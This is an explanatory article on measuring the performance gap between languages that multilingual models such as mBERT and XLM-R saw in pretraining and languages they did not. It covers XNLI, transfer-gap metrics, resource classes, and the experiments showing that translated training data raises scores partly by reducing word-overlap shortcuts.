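# Measuring the gap between languages a model was pretrained on and languages it was not

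## What counts as an unseen language, and how a gap is calculated

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes text in many languages. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and no model covers them all. The two models most often used in research on this subject, Google's mBERT and Facebook AI's XLM-R, were trained on text in 104 and 100 languages respectively. Both can process a sentence in Wolof or Bambara, which are not among those languages, but they usually do worse on it than on a sentence in Spanish. Researchers measure this gap by giving a model the same task in many languages and comparing its scores. The meaning of the gap depends on which languages count as unseen and which scores are compared.

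### From raw text to a test score

Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the network on huge amounts of ordinary, unlabelled text. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes how XLM-R was trained to predict words that had been hidden in web text. The second stage, fine-tuning, is much shorter and continues the training on labelled examples of one task.

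One common task is natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A pair from the fifteen-language test set that Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, built runs "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave", and its label is entailment. Another is topic classification. Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIB-200*, asked four annotators for the topic of a sentence that begins "The major organ of the circulatory system is the heart". Two chose science and two chose health, and the lead annotator had to settle it. (Their test set covers 205 languages.)

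Before the network processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Developers derive this vocabulary from a sample of text. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that letter sequences that are frequent in the sample become single tokens. Rarer ones stay split into short pieces, in some tokenizers down to individual bytes. XLM-R's vocabulary has 250,000 entries, and *Tokka-Bench* (2026) lists 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3. Even with vocabularies this large, a common English word tends to be one token, while a word in a rarely written language takes several. The usual measure is fertility, the number of tokens per word. *Tokka-Bench* cites a 2023 finding by Petrov and colleagues that the same content can take up to 15 times as many tokens in a low-resource language.

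Accuracy tends to be lower in languages with high fertility. *The Token Tax* (2025) fitted 50 regressions, for ten models on five subjects, and found a negative slope in every one, statistically significant in 24. These results do not show that the tokenizer causes the lower accuracy, because a language that is scarce in the training text gets both a poor tokenizer and little pretraining, and the regressions cannot separate the two effects.

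Tokenizers that cannot fall back on bytes replace characters outside their vocabulary with a generic "unknown" token, so the network never receives that information. In *UNKs Everywhere*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) built a separate vocabulary for each of 21 languages and measured the share of its tokens that mBERT's vocabulary could not compose. The share was 86% for Amharic, 79% for Khmer and 1% for Māori, all of which were absent from mBERT's pretraining. Across the languages tested, the share of unknown tokens correlated at −0.80 with mBERT's score at finding names in text.

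### Three levels of exposure

A language is *seen* if the model's developers list it as part of the pretraining text, and *unseen* if it is not on that list. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal, 2024) uses nearly the same rule, and also counts a language as unseen when its presence is not meaningfully documented.

Whether a language is unseen depends on the model. Amharic, Khmer and Sinhala are unseen for mBERT, but XLM-R's pretraining languages include all three. Even a major language can be unseen, as French is for the models in *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026).

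A list of pretraining languages is a crude way to separate seen languages from unseen ones. XLM-R's list counts both English, with 300.8 GiB of text, and Oromo, with 0.1 GiB, as seen. It also has separate entries for Hindi and for Hindi in Latin letters, since a model may have seen plenty of text in a language in one script and none in another.

There are three levels of exposure to keep apart: whether the language was in the pretraining data, whether its script was, and whether the language was in the fine-tuning data. Most combinations occur. When researchers fine-tune XLM-R on English and test it on Swahili, the model has seen Swahili in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. Māori was not in mBERT's pretraining data, but it uses a script that was common there. N'Ko, a West African language with its own alphabet, is unseen for XLM-R in both language and script, but Adelani and colleagues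 fine-tuned the model on N'Ko sentences before testing it on N'Ko, so the language was no longer entirely new to the model at test time.

When a paper compares several models, a language that is unseen for one may have been in another's pretraining data. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) sort their test languages into pretraining languages, unseen languages in seen scripts, and languages in unseen scripts, based on their own models' pretraining. As they point out, XLM-R, one of their baselines, was pretrained on most of the languages in the two "unseen" groups, so that heading is wrong for some rows of the results table. The same problem arises when a single model is trained in several stages. In *Distilling Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2025), 154 of 201 test languages are missing from the data used to train the model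 to match images with text, but its text component started out as XLM-R, so the paper has to regroup the 154 by whether XLM-R was pretrained on them.

Unseen languages also differ greatly from one another. *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) compares mBERT, fine-tuned on labelled data in languages outside its list, with an older kind of network that had no multilingual pretraining. At labelling parts of speech in Faroese, a close relative of Danish and Icelandic, mBERT scored 96.3 and the older network 95.4. In Uyghur, mBERT scored 77.0 and the older network 90.0. Uyghur uses a form of the Arabic script, which mBERT's pretraining text did contain, so "seen script" is evidently a matter of degree too. Counts by Pfeiffer and colleagues also show differences among languages in Arabic script, with mBERT's vocabulary failing on 1%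 of tokens in Arabic, 5% in Urdu and 30% in Sindhi, whose alphabet has many extra letters.

### Five ways to train and test

Whether the fine-tuning data includes a language depends on which of five common protocols the researchers use. In the table, the target language is the one they want to score.

| Protocol | Text for fine-tuning | Text for testing | Is the target language still new at test time? |
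|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Labelled data in one other language, usually English | Target language | New to fine-tuning; entirely new if pretraining lacked it too |
| Translate-train | The English data, machine-translated into the target language (one model per language) | Target language | No, but if pretraining lacked it, all the model has had is machine translation |
| Translate-train-all | The machine translations into all target languages together (one model in total) | Target language | No, with the same proviso |
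| Translate-test | English | Target-language test items, machine-translated into English | Yes, but it never reaches the model; the translation system has to cope with it |
| In-language training | Human-written or human-translated data in the target language | Target language | No |

Translate-train and translate-test go back to the XNLI paper, where Conneau and colleagues noted their practical drawbacks: translate-train requires maintaining a classifier for every language, and translate-test requires running a translation system on every input. Both methods are limited by the quality of the translation. They also need a translation system for the language, which rules them out for most languages missing from pretraining lists.

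The choice of protocol can matter more than the choice of model. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages, tested mBERT on finding names in text. The model averaged 62.2 when fine-tuned on English and 88.3 when fine-tuned on each target language.

Two papers may also use the same name for different protocols. Hu and colleagues tuned every setting on English data and advised others to do the same. In the XLM-R paper, Conneau and colleagues chose the final model using small labelled sets in the target languages, and conceded that this is not fully zero-shot. For an earlier model, choosing a separate version for each language gave 71.3% on XNLI, and choosing one for all languages gave 70.7%. In work on chatbots, "zero-shot" instead means prompting a model with no labelled examples in any language. Sometimes the protocol is unclear. *A Systematic Comparison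 of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) fine-tunes on English for XNLI, which remains ordinary practice. For SIB-200, its text describes in-language training on each language's own 701 sentences, but its table gives the training language as English, which would make it zero-shot transfer.

### The transfer gap and the seen-unseen difference

Hu and colleagues defined the *transfer gap* as the English score minus the average score over the other languages. With $s_l$ for the score in language $l$ and $T$ for the set of tested languages other than English:

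$$\text{transfer gap} = s_{\text{English}} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{l \in T} s_l$$

Conneau and colleagues report that XLM-R, in zero-shot transfer on XNLI, has an accuracy of 89.1% in English and between 73.8% (Urdu) and 85.1% (Spanish) in the other fourteen languages. The mean of those fourteen is 80.3%, so the transfer gap is 8.8 points. Subtracting the paper's headline average of 80.9% would understate the gap, because that average includes English. Hu and colleagues did their own fine-tuning runs and got a gap of 10.2 points for XLM-R on the same test, so a difference of about a point between two papers means little.

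A gap of zero is taken to indicate perfect transfer, but a model that guessed at random in every language would also get it. Ranking systems by gap can also give a different order from ranking them by score. On XNLI, zero-shot XLM-R averaged 79.2% with a gap of 10.2, while mBERT with translate-train averaged 74.6% with a gap of 7.3. Anyone choosing by the gap would pick the system that is worse on average. Later papers nonetheless present a small gap as a merit in itself, and *XLM-E* (Chi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does so for its own model.

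Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, object that the transfer gap ignores how hard the task is in each language. They instead divide the score in a language after fine-tuning on English by the score in that language after fine-tuning on the language itself. For mBERT on XNLI, with machine-translated training data in the denominator, the ratio is 81.2% for Swahili and 95.7% for Spanish. This corrects for difficulty, but the ratio can be high either because transfer from English works well or because fine-tuning on the language itself works badly too. Urdu's ratio is 94.7%, slightly higher than French's 93.4%, although mBERT's zero-shot accuracy in the XLM-R paper is 58.0% in Urdu and 73.8% in French.

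For the subject at hand the transfer gap has a more basic limitation, which is that it takes no account of pretraining. It sets English against everything else. Hu and colleagues drew their 40 languages from the hundred largest Wikipedias, partly because mBERT and similar models already covered those, and all fifteen XNLI languages are on XLM-R's list. A transfer gap for XLM-R on XNLI is a gap among seen languages. To measure the cost of being left out of pretraining, one needs the *seen-unseen difference*, with $S$ for the seen languages (English among them) and $U$ for the unseen ones:

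$$\text{seen-unseen difference} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S} s_l - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{l \in U} s_l$$

The two measures can move in opposite directions. This example uses invented scores for a model tested in English, one other seen language (A), and two unseen languages (B and C).

| | Starting point | A improves | English gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (seen) | 90 | 90 | 84 |
| A (seen) | 78 | 87 | 78 |
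| B (unseen) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C (unseen) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Transfer gap | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| Seen-unseen difference | 24 | 28.5 | 21 |

Both measures start at 24. Suppose the developers add pretraining text in A and its score rises by nine points. A is one of three languages other than English, so the transfer gap falls by 9/3 = 3. It is also one of two seen languages, so the seen-unseen difference rises by 9/2 = 4.5. One paper could report that the model has become more equal and another that it has become less equal, using the same four scores, though nothing has changed for speakers of B and C. In the last column, both measures shrink although no language has gained anything, so either measure should be reported alongside the raw scores.

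Both formulas subtract one language's score from another's. Hu and colleagues caution that this makes sense only if the test items are comparable, and in several of their tasks the items differ between languages. XNLI and SIB-200 avoid this problem because they are parallel benchmarks, with the same items translated into each language.

### Resource classes

Besides being absent from pretraining, unseen languages tend to have fewer dictionaries, fewer labelled datasets and worse translation systems than seen ones. To account for this, many papers sort languages by the scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It groups languages into six clusters, based on the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which serves as the measure of unlabelled text.

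| Class | Data | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Maltese, Irish, Lao | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Much unlabelled text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
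| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, French | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The class describes a language in general, while the seen label describes its relation to one model, so neither can replace the other. Irish, Lao, Maltese and Zulu are all in class 2, but only Irish and Lao of these four are on XLM-R's list. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal found that the correlation between a language's class and its share of the pretraining text was 0.52 for mBERT, 0.48 for XLM-R and 0.18 for GPT-3. Researchers use the class mostly when a company has not published what its model was trained on, and the weakest of these correlations is for GPT-3, a commercial model. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorts languages by number of speakers and by vitality, meaning how securely a community still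 uses the language. These measures are closer to what matters for the people concerned, but they are no better a guide to which languages a particular model was trained on.

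## XNLI: fifteen languages and the first translate-train comparison

Many of the published transfer gaps come from XNLI, which researchers at Facebook AI and New York University released in 2018. At the time, English had close to a million labelled NLI pairs. Other languages had very few, and the closest thing to a multilingual test set had 1,332 pairs in four of those languages.

### How the test set came about

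Conneau and colleagues wanted to extend MultiNLI, an English corpus, but its test set was private, so they collected 7,500 new English pairs by the same method, 2,490 for development and 5,010 for testing. They took 250 sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone calls, government documents, the 9/11 report and the 1922 novel *Captain Blood*. For each sentence (the premise), crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses, one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. Four other workers then labelled each pair, and for 93% of the pairs at least three of the five labels agreed. The XNLI paper describes the final label as the majority vote. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, inspected the files and found that the final label is the original worker's, so a pair can have a label that most of its annotators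 rejected.

Professional translators then translated every sentence into fourteen other languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. They translated premises and hypotheses separately so that they could not add context from the premise to the hypothesis. The team reused the English labels for the translations.

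This only works if the relation between the two sentences survives translation. Conneau and colleagues found one case where it did not. In English, "standing" entails "upright", but the Chinese version had "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". They thought such cases were rare, and checked by having bilingual annotators relabel 100 examples in English and a different 100 in French. The annotators recovered the original English label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French.

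That is weak evidence. With 100 examples per language, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points. French is also among the languages that translators and translation systems handle best, so the check is a poor guide to Hindi, Urdu or Swahili, where other researchers later found errors.

The accuracy scale also has a higher floor than the 33% expected from random guessing. In earlier work on MultiNLI, a classifier given only the hypothesis reached 53% in English, because crowdworkers tend to write contradictions with words like "no" and "never". This pattern remains after translation. In all fifteen languages, a word for "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest cues for contradiction.

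### Translating 393,000 training pairs

XNLI's only human-written training data is the English MultiNLI training set, which has 392,702 pairs according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "xnli"*. Paying annotators to write as many pairs in each of the other fourteen languages was impractical, so for translate-train the team translated the whole set with Facebook's in-house systems, producing about 5.5 million pairs.

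Conneau, Lample and colleagues offer these translations for download on the data's web page, *The Cross-Lingual NLI Corpus (XNLI)*, so anyone working on the fourteen languages can skip the translation step. Anyone who wants another language or a better translation has to translate the whole set again, which can still take too long. *XITE* (2026), which tests a method of transferring sentiment analysis and NLI between languages, includes a translate-train baseline for sentiment but not for NLI, because translating the XNLI training set would have been "prohibitively time-consuming".

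### The 2018 baselines

The XNLI paper predates models like mBERT, and its main systems use a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Conneau and colleagues tried it with translate-test and translate-train. They also built an "aligned encoder", which needs no translation system. They trained a network on English NLI, then trained a second network for each other language so that its numerical representation of a sentence nearly matched the English network's representation of the English translation. The English classifier could then handle the new language directly. A much simpler system averaged each sentence's word vectors.

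The table gives accuracy in percent. The means and gaps follow from the paper's scores for each language.

| System (2018) | English | Mean of other 14 | Transfer gap | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, translate-test | 73.7 | 66.8 | 6.9 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| BiLSTM, aligned encoder | 73.7 | 65.0 | 8.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| BiLSTM, translate-train | 73.7 | 64.8 | 8.9 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Averaged word vectors | 64.5 | 57.9 | 6.6 | 50.4 | 52.2 |

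Translate-test was best in all fourteen languages. Translate-train, the baseline that later work tried to beat, performed about as well as the aligned encoder. The averaged word vectors were the worst system but had the smallest gap between English and the other languages, because they did poorly in English too.

Translate-test's largest lead over the aligned encoder was six points, in Swahili. The paper attributes this partly to a shortage of data for aligning Swahili with English. Most languages had at least 500,000 sentence pairs for alignment, but Urdu had only 64,000 and Swahili 42,000. The Swahili pairs came from a news site and a translation of the Quran. Facebook's translation systems were trained on far more data.

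The XNLI paper also reports that the scores of the translation-based systems closely track translation quality, but the fit looks looser for translate-train. The English-to-Swahili and English-to-Russian translation systems had similar scores on BLEU (24.6 and 24.9), which measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one. Translate-train nonetheless scored 58.2% in Swahili and 66.5% in Russian. BLEU scores are not strictly comparable between target languages, but the difference suggests that bad translation was not the only reason for the lower Swahili score.

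### mBERT and XLM-R

Google pretrained mBERT on Wikipedia text in many languages, without translated sentences to link them. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) still found it "surprisingly good" at zero-shot transfer, which worked best between languages with similar structure. On XNLI, its performance was very uneven across languages. The next table uses scores from the XLM-R paper, in which Conneau and colleagues compare their model with mBERT and XLM-100, an earlier Facebook model pretrained on Wikipedia in 100 languages.

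| Model and protocol | English | Mean of other 14 | Transfer gap | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, zero-shot | 82.1 | 65.2 | 16.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| XLM-100, zero-shot | 83.7 | 69.8 | 13.9 | 58.0 | 62.4 |
| XLM-100, translate-train | 82.9 | 73.6 | 9.3 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| XLM-100, translate-train-all | 84.5 | 76.3 | 8.2 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| XLM-R, zero-shot | 89.1 | 80.3 | 8.8 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
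| XLM-R, translate-train-all | 89.1 | 83.2 | 5.9 | 78.0 | 78.1 |

Compared with the aligned encoder of 2018, mBERT gained 8.4 points in English but only 0.2 points on the average of the other languages, which doubled the transfer gap. French and Spanish rose by about six points, while Thai fell by eight and Swahili by five. The comparison favors the aligned encoder a bit because, unlike mBERT, it was trained on translated sentences. Still, mBERT's 50.4% in Swahili equals the score of the averaged word vectors and is below the 53% that a classifier can get in English without the premise.

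When Hu and colleagues ran mBERT themselves, it averaged 65.4% over all fifteen languages in zero-shot transfer, about nine points less than with translate-train. The gain from translated training data varies by language in the XLM-100 rows. Fine-tuning on Swahili translations raised Swahili by 8.5 points, but fine-tuning on Urdu translations left Urdu at 62.4%. Urdu improved only under translate-train-all, when the model trained on all the languages together, so a language can gain more from translations into other languages than from its own.

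For XLM-R, translate-train-all lowers the gap from 8.8 points to 5.9 (89.1 − 83.2). English has the same score under both protocols, so the 2.9-point reduction comes entirely from better scores in the other languages. Swahili gained 4.1 points and Urdu 4.3, more than the average, but both are still 11 points behind English.

The first version of the XLM-R paper, from November 2019, reported slightly different figures. Zero-shot transfer scored 88.8% in English and averaged 79.4% in the other languages, a gap of 9.4 points. Translate-train-all scored 88.7% and 81.9%, a gap of 6.8 points. Artetxe and colleagues use these early scores in their own comparison. They also argue that XNLI overstates the gap, and that translate-train works mainly because it trains the model on translated text, whatever the language.

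### What retranslation changed

The 2018 training translations were sometimes very bad. In *XNLI 2.0*, Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023) give examples, including a sentence about a broken Walkman whose Swahili translation was "My broke my sasa sasa sasa up up up up up up". (*Sasa* means "now".) They say such errors are common but give no rate. They retranslated the whole training set with Google Translate and fine-tuned XLM-R Base, the smaller version of XLM-R, on each of the fifteen languages in turn.

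On the original XNLI test set, the model fine-tuned on English scored 83.7% in English and averaged 72.4% in the other fourteen languages, a gap of 11.3 points. Fine-tuning on new translations into each language raised that average to 76.0% and narrowed the gap to 7.7 points. Swahili rose from 65.0% to 70.8% and Urdu from 65.0% to 69.8%. Average accuracy over all fifteen languages was lowest when the model was fine-tuned on English and highest when it was fine-tuned on Thai. The results include no run on the old translations, so it is unclear how much the better translations contributed.

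Upadhyay and Upadhya also replaced the human-translated test set with Google's translations, and they report that average accuracy rose again, by 2.5 to 3 points. They credit the new training data, but the gain must have come from the new test set, because the model fine-tuned on English used no translated training data and still improved from 73.1% to 76.6%. That model's gap shrank from 11.3 to 7.6 points, about the same reduction as translate-train had achieved on the original test. Google's translations may have fixed some of the human translators' errors, or machine-translated sentences may be easier to classify. Either way, a transfer gap on XNLI depends on how the test was translated as well as on the model.

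### A gap among seen languages

XLM-R was pretrained on all fifteen XNLI languages, so its gap is between languages with a lot of pretraining data and languages with little. The pretraining data included 300.8 GiB of English, 5.7 GiB of Urdu and 1.6 GiB of Swahili.

A smaller experiment in the XLM-R paper shows more clearly how much coverage matters. Conneau and colleagues pretrained a model on seven languages twice, first with Wikipedia and then with a much larger collection of web pages, and fine-tuned both versions on English. The version trained on web pages scored 3.4 points higher on English, 4.6 higher on Urdu and 10.4 higher on Swahili, which rose from 60.8% to 71.2%. Web pages also differ from Wikipedia in style, so the gains are not purely an effect of size. Still, Swahili counts as a seen language in both versions, even though their scores on it differ by ten points.

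The same paper reports an even starker case, in which models pretrained only on Swahili or Urdu Wikipedia did about as well as a network with no pretraining. The usual definition counts each language as seen by its model, even though pretraining on it made little difference.

With network size held fixed, average XNLI accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.7% as the number of pretraining languages grew from 7 to 100. Accuracy on Swahili and Urdu improved until there were about fifteen languages, then declined along with the rest. A larger network offsets some of the loss.

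mBERT may not have been pretrained on one XNLI language, Thai. The first multilingual release of BERT left out Thai because Thai text is difficult to split into words, according to ThAIKeras' *BERT-th*, a Thai-only version of the model. Google later added Thai. It is not clear which release produced the published Thai score of 55.8%. The XLM-R paper lists 102 languages for mBERT in its results table, which would fit the first release, and 104 in its appendix. If the score came from the first release, the seen-unseen difference is 67.1 − 55.8 = 11.3 points. However, a single unseen language is very weak evidence, and Swahili, which mBERT had seen, scored lower than Thai.

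### XNLI in 2026

Researchers still use XNLI widely, but often only some of its languages. *BidirLM* (2026) includes it among the tasks for testing fine-tuned models. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Southeast Asian languages, calls it a standard benchmark but uses only Thai and Vietnamese, the two languages in XNLI from that region, plus English and Chinese. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* covers eight of the fifteen languages. XNLI averages from these partial evaluations can't be compared with XLM-R's, because dropping Swahili and Urdu alone would raise the average.

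Some work has also changed the protocol. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the chatbot model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct six solved examples in the prompt and asks it to label a new pair, with no fine-tuning.

XNLI also serves as training data. *SEA-NLI* (2026) fine-tunes XLM-R and two newer models on XNLI and an older English corpus, then tests them on inferences about Southeast Asian culture. XNLI could not provide such a test because, as its 2018 paper acknowledges, a translated corpus misses cultural differences between language communities.

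XNLI can be used to compare seen and unseen languages only with models whose pretraining left out some of its fifteen languages. The models Kesen and colleagues built to process text as images are one example. Another is the small model that Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) pretrained in *ModernELECTRA* on 46 languages, chosen mainly to cover the European Union, its neighbours and the largest world markets. It averages 71.5% on the XNLI languages it covers and 69.0% on what appears to be all fifteen.

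Those two averages are close partly because the second still consists mostly of seen languages. If $u$ of the fifteen languages are unseen, the difference between seen and unseen languages is $2.5 \times 15/u$ points, where 2.5 is the drop in the average. With three unseen languages, for example, it would be 12.5 points.

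## Why translate-train raises XNLI scores: the back-translation experiment

Translate-train changes two things about the training data at once. It puts the data into the test language, and a model fine-tuned on NLI in Swahili should do better in Swahili than one fine-tuned only in English. It also replaces sentences that people wrote with machine translations. Artetxe and colleagues questioned in 2020 whether the first change explains the higher scores. The test sentences in fourteen of XNLI's fifteen languages are translations too, so translate-train might help because the training text comes to resemble the test text, whatever language it is in.

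### Five versions of one training set

To separate the two effects, the team fine-tuned XLM-R on five versions of the English MultiNLI training set: the original, two English paraphrases, and translations into Spanish and Finnish. They made the paraphrases by back-translation, running every sentence through a translation system into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English. Spanish is one of XNLI's fifteen languages, while Finnish is not and is unrelated to any of them.

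Singh and colleagues found in 2019 that mixing translations into the training data helps, and they attributed this to data augmentation, meaning that a model learns more from a larger or more varied training set. The five-way design rules this out. Each version replaces the original, so all five have the same number of examples. MultiNLI also repeats each premise with several hypotheses, and a translation system that samples its output could have worded the premise differently each time. The team used one translation for all occurrences of a sentence, so the number of distinct sentences stayed the same too.

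The table shows accuracy in percent on XNLI's development set, averaged over five runs. The fourteen-language means and the gaps are calculated from the paper's scores for each language.

| Fine-tuning data | English | Mean of other 14 | Transfer gap | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 | 81.0 |
| English, back-translated through Spanish | 90.2 | 82.6 | 7.6 | 83.1 |
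| English, back-translated through Finnish | 89.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 | 83.2 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 89.9 | 82.4 | 7.5 | 82.9 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 90.2 | 82.9 | 7.3 | 83.4 |

Fine-tuning on Finnish gave the best average, 83.4%, compared with 81.0% for the original English. XNLI has no Finnish test, so practice in the test language can't explain the gain. Fine-tuning on back-translated English also raised the average by more than two points, even though the training text was still in English. The language of the translated training text hardly mattered, since Finnish and English back-translated through Finnish differed by only 0.2 points, as did Spanish and English back-translated through Spanish.

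Fine-tuning on Spanish translations, as in ordinary translate-train, raised accuracy on the Spanish test from 85.5% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning on Finnish translations instead raised it to 86.9%, so 1.4 of the 1.8 points did not depend on training in Spanish.

On XNLI's test set, the Finnish-trained model averaged 82.4%. That equals the translate-train-all result in the first version of the XLM-R paper, which needed a translation system for each of fourteen languages. (The later version did about a point better.)

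The effect was larger for translate-test, where a human translates the test items out of English and a machine translates them back. RoBERTa, the English-only counterpart of XLM-R, rose from 77.7% to 82.3% when fine-tuned on English back-translated through Finnish instead of the original English. For XLM-R on the same test, training on translated text mattered more than training in the test language. It scored 81.3% after fine-tuning on the back-translated English, 80.5% after fine-tuning on the Finnish translation, and 77.9% after fine-tuning on the original English.

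Fine-tuning on back-translated data has since become a transfer method. *To Translate or Not to Translate* (2023) compares it with translate-train and translate-test for low-resource languages, and *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) applies it to questions about images.

### Word overlap as a false cue

The 2020 paper's explanation of why it matters whether the training text is a translation starts from the fact that XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. In an invented example, the premise is "She bought a used car last week" and the hypothesis is "She bought a car", so every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. One translator might write "Compró un coche usado la semana pasada" for the premise, and another "Ella adquirió un auto" for the hypothesis. Both are good Spanish, but the only word they share is "un".

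NLI models are sensitive to word overlap between the premise and hypothesis because it is a useful shortcut in the training data. Annotators often produce an entailed hypothesis by dropping words from the premise, so a model learns to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. When the two sentences have been translated separately, they share fewer words, and the model predicts entailment too rarely. A model fine-tuned on translated data has less chance to learn the shortcut, since machine-translating the sentences separately also lowers the overlap in training.

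The models' predictions fit this account. XNLI's three labels are equally common, so each should make up 33.3% of predictions. XLM-R fine-tuned on the original English predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of pairs in the other languages. It predicted neutral for 37.8% of those pairs. When fine-tuned instead on English back-translated through Finnish, it predicted entailment 33.1% of the time.

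Artetxe and colleagues then tested how much this bias lowers accuracy. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. For each language, they added a constant to each label's score so that the model predicted each label as often as it was the correct answer. This adds no knowledge of any language, but it raised the English-trained model's accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%. They call the procedure "a form of cheating" because it uses the correct label shares of the set being evaluated. They use it on this set only for analysis.

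Label bias explains only part of the difference. With the same correction, the Finnish-trained model rose from 83.4% to 83.8%, and its lead shrank from 2.4 points to 1.4. The correction is the same constant for every pair, so it fixes the average bias but can't adjust for which pairs lost their shared words. Some of the remaining lead may therefore also come from overlap.

The paper infers the drop in overlap without measuring it. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) provides later support, using a translation system adapted to text like MultiNLI for translate-test. RoBERTa scored 80.8% on XNLI when the system translated sentence by sentence and 83.8% when it translated premise and hypothesis together. The overlap account predicts this gain, but the system may also translate more accurately when it has both sentences as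 context.

### Test sets written in Spanish and Basque

If translated training data helps only because the test set is also translated, the benefit should disappear on a test set that was not translated. Artetxe and colleagues knew of no such NLI test set in a language other than English, so they built one in Spanish. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper, an economics forum and a celebrity magazine, and asked native speakers to write three hypotheses for each, one per label. They then had the resulting 2,490 pairs professionally translated into English.

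| XLM-R fine-tuned on | XNLI in Spanish (translated from English) | New set in Spanish (original) | New set in English (translated from Spanish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English through Spanish | 87.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| English through Finnish | 86.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 87.5 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 87.1 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

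On the original Spanish, the five models score within 0.6 points of each other, and scores vary by about 0.3 points between runs. Real translate-train, in the fourth row, gains only 0.3 points. On the English translation of the same pairs, the model trained on original English scores lowest of the five.

On XNLI's development set, the model in the first row scored 90.5% in English, five points more than in Spanish. On the new set, it scored 3.5 points less in English than in Spanish, so the gap reversed along with the direction of translation. If translation lowers accuracy equally in both directions and the two sets are otherwise alike, translation accounts for a little over four points of the XNLI gap and Spanish itself for less than one. These assumptions are crude, since the sentences come from different sources, but the estimate shows how much of a measured transfer gap can come from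 the test set.

The claim that XNLI overstates the transfer gap is therefore convincing for Spanish, a language with plenty of pretraining text. It explains less of the gap for Swahili. Training on the Finnish translations instead of the original English data raised the Swahili score from 72.8% to 76.5%, but the gap to English only shrank from 17.6 points to 13.7.

The result is less clear for Basque than for Spanish. *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) includes a machine translation of XNLI into Basque, a version of it corrected by professionals, and a small native test of 621 pairs based on Basque news. Entailed hypotheses share the most words with their premises in the translated versions, but contradictions share about as many in the native test. The table shows how many points three models gained from translate-train over zero-shot transfer.

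| Model | Uncorrected machine translation | Corrected translation | Written in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| IXAmBERT | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| mBERT | 13.4 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

On average the gain was about two points smaller on native Basque than on the corrected translation, in line with the Spanish experiment, but it did not vanish. For XLM-R it was practically the same on both. With 621 pairs, each score has a margin of error of more than three points, so the results for XLM-R and IXAmBERT could be noise, but mBERT's ten-point gain is too large for that. Heredia and colleagues suggest that mBERT benefits most because it had less Basque in pretraining than the others. If so, training in the test language does help a model that had little pretraining in it, and the finding from Finnish holds best for models and languages with good pretraining.

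### What translated training data makes worse

The 2020 paper also tested the models on the NLI Stress Tests, English tests that each target one weakness. Fine-tuning XLM-R on Finnish translations instead of the original English raised its accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8% on pairs with misleading word overlap, and from 61.2% to 68.5% on pairs with misleading negation words. This is further evidence that translation weakens the shortcuts.

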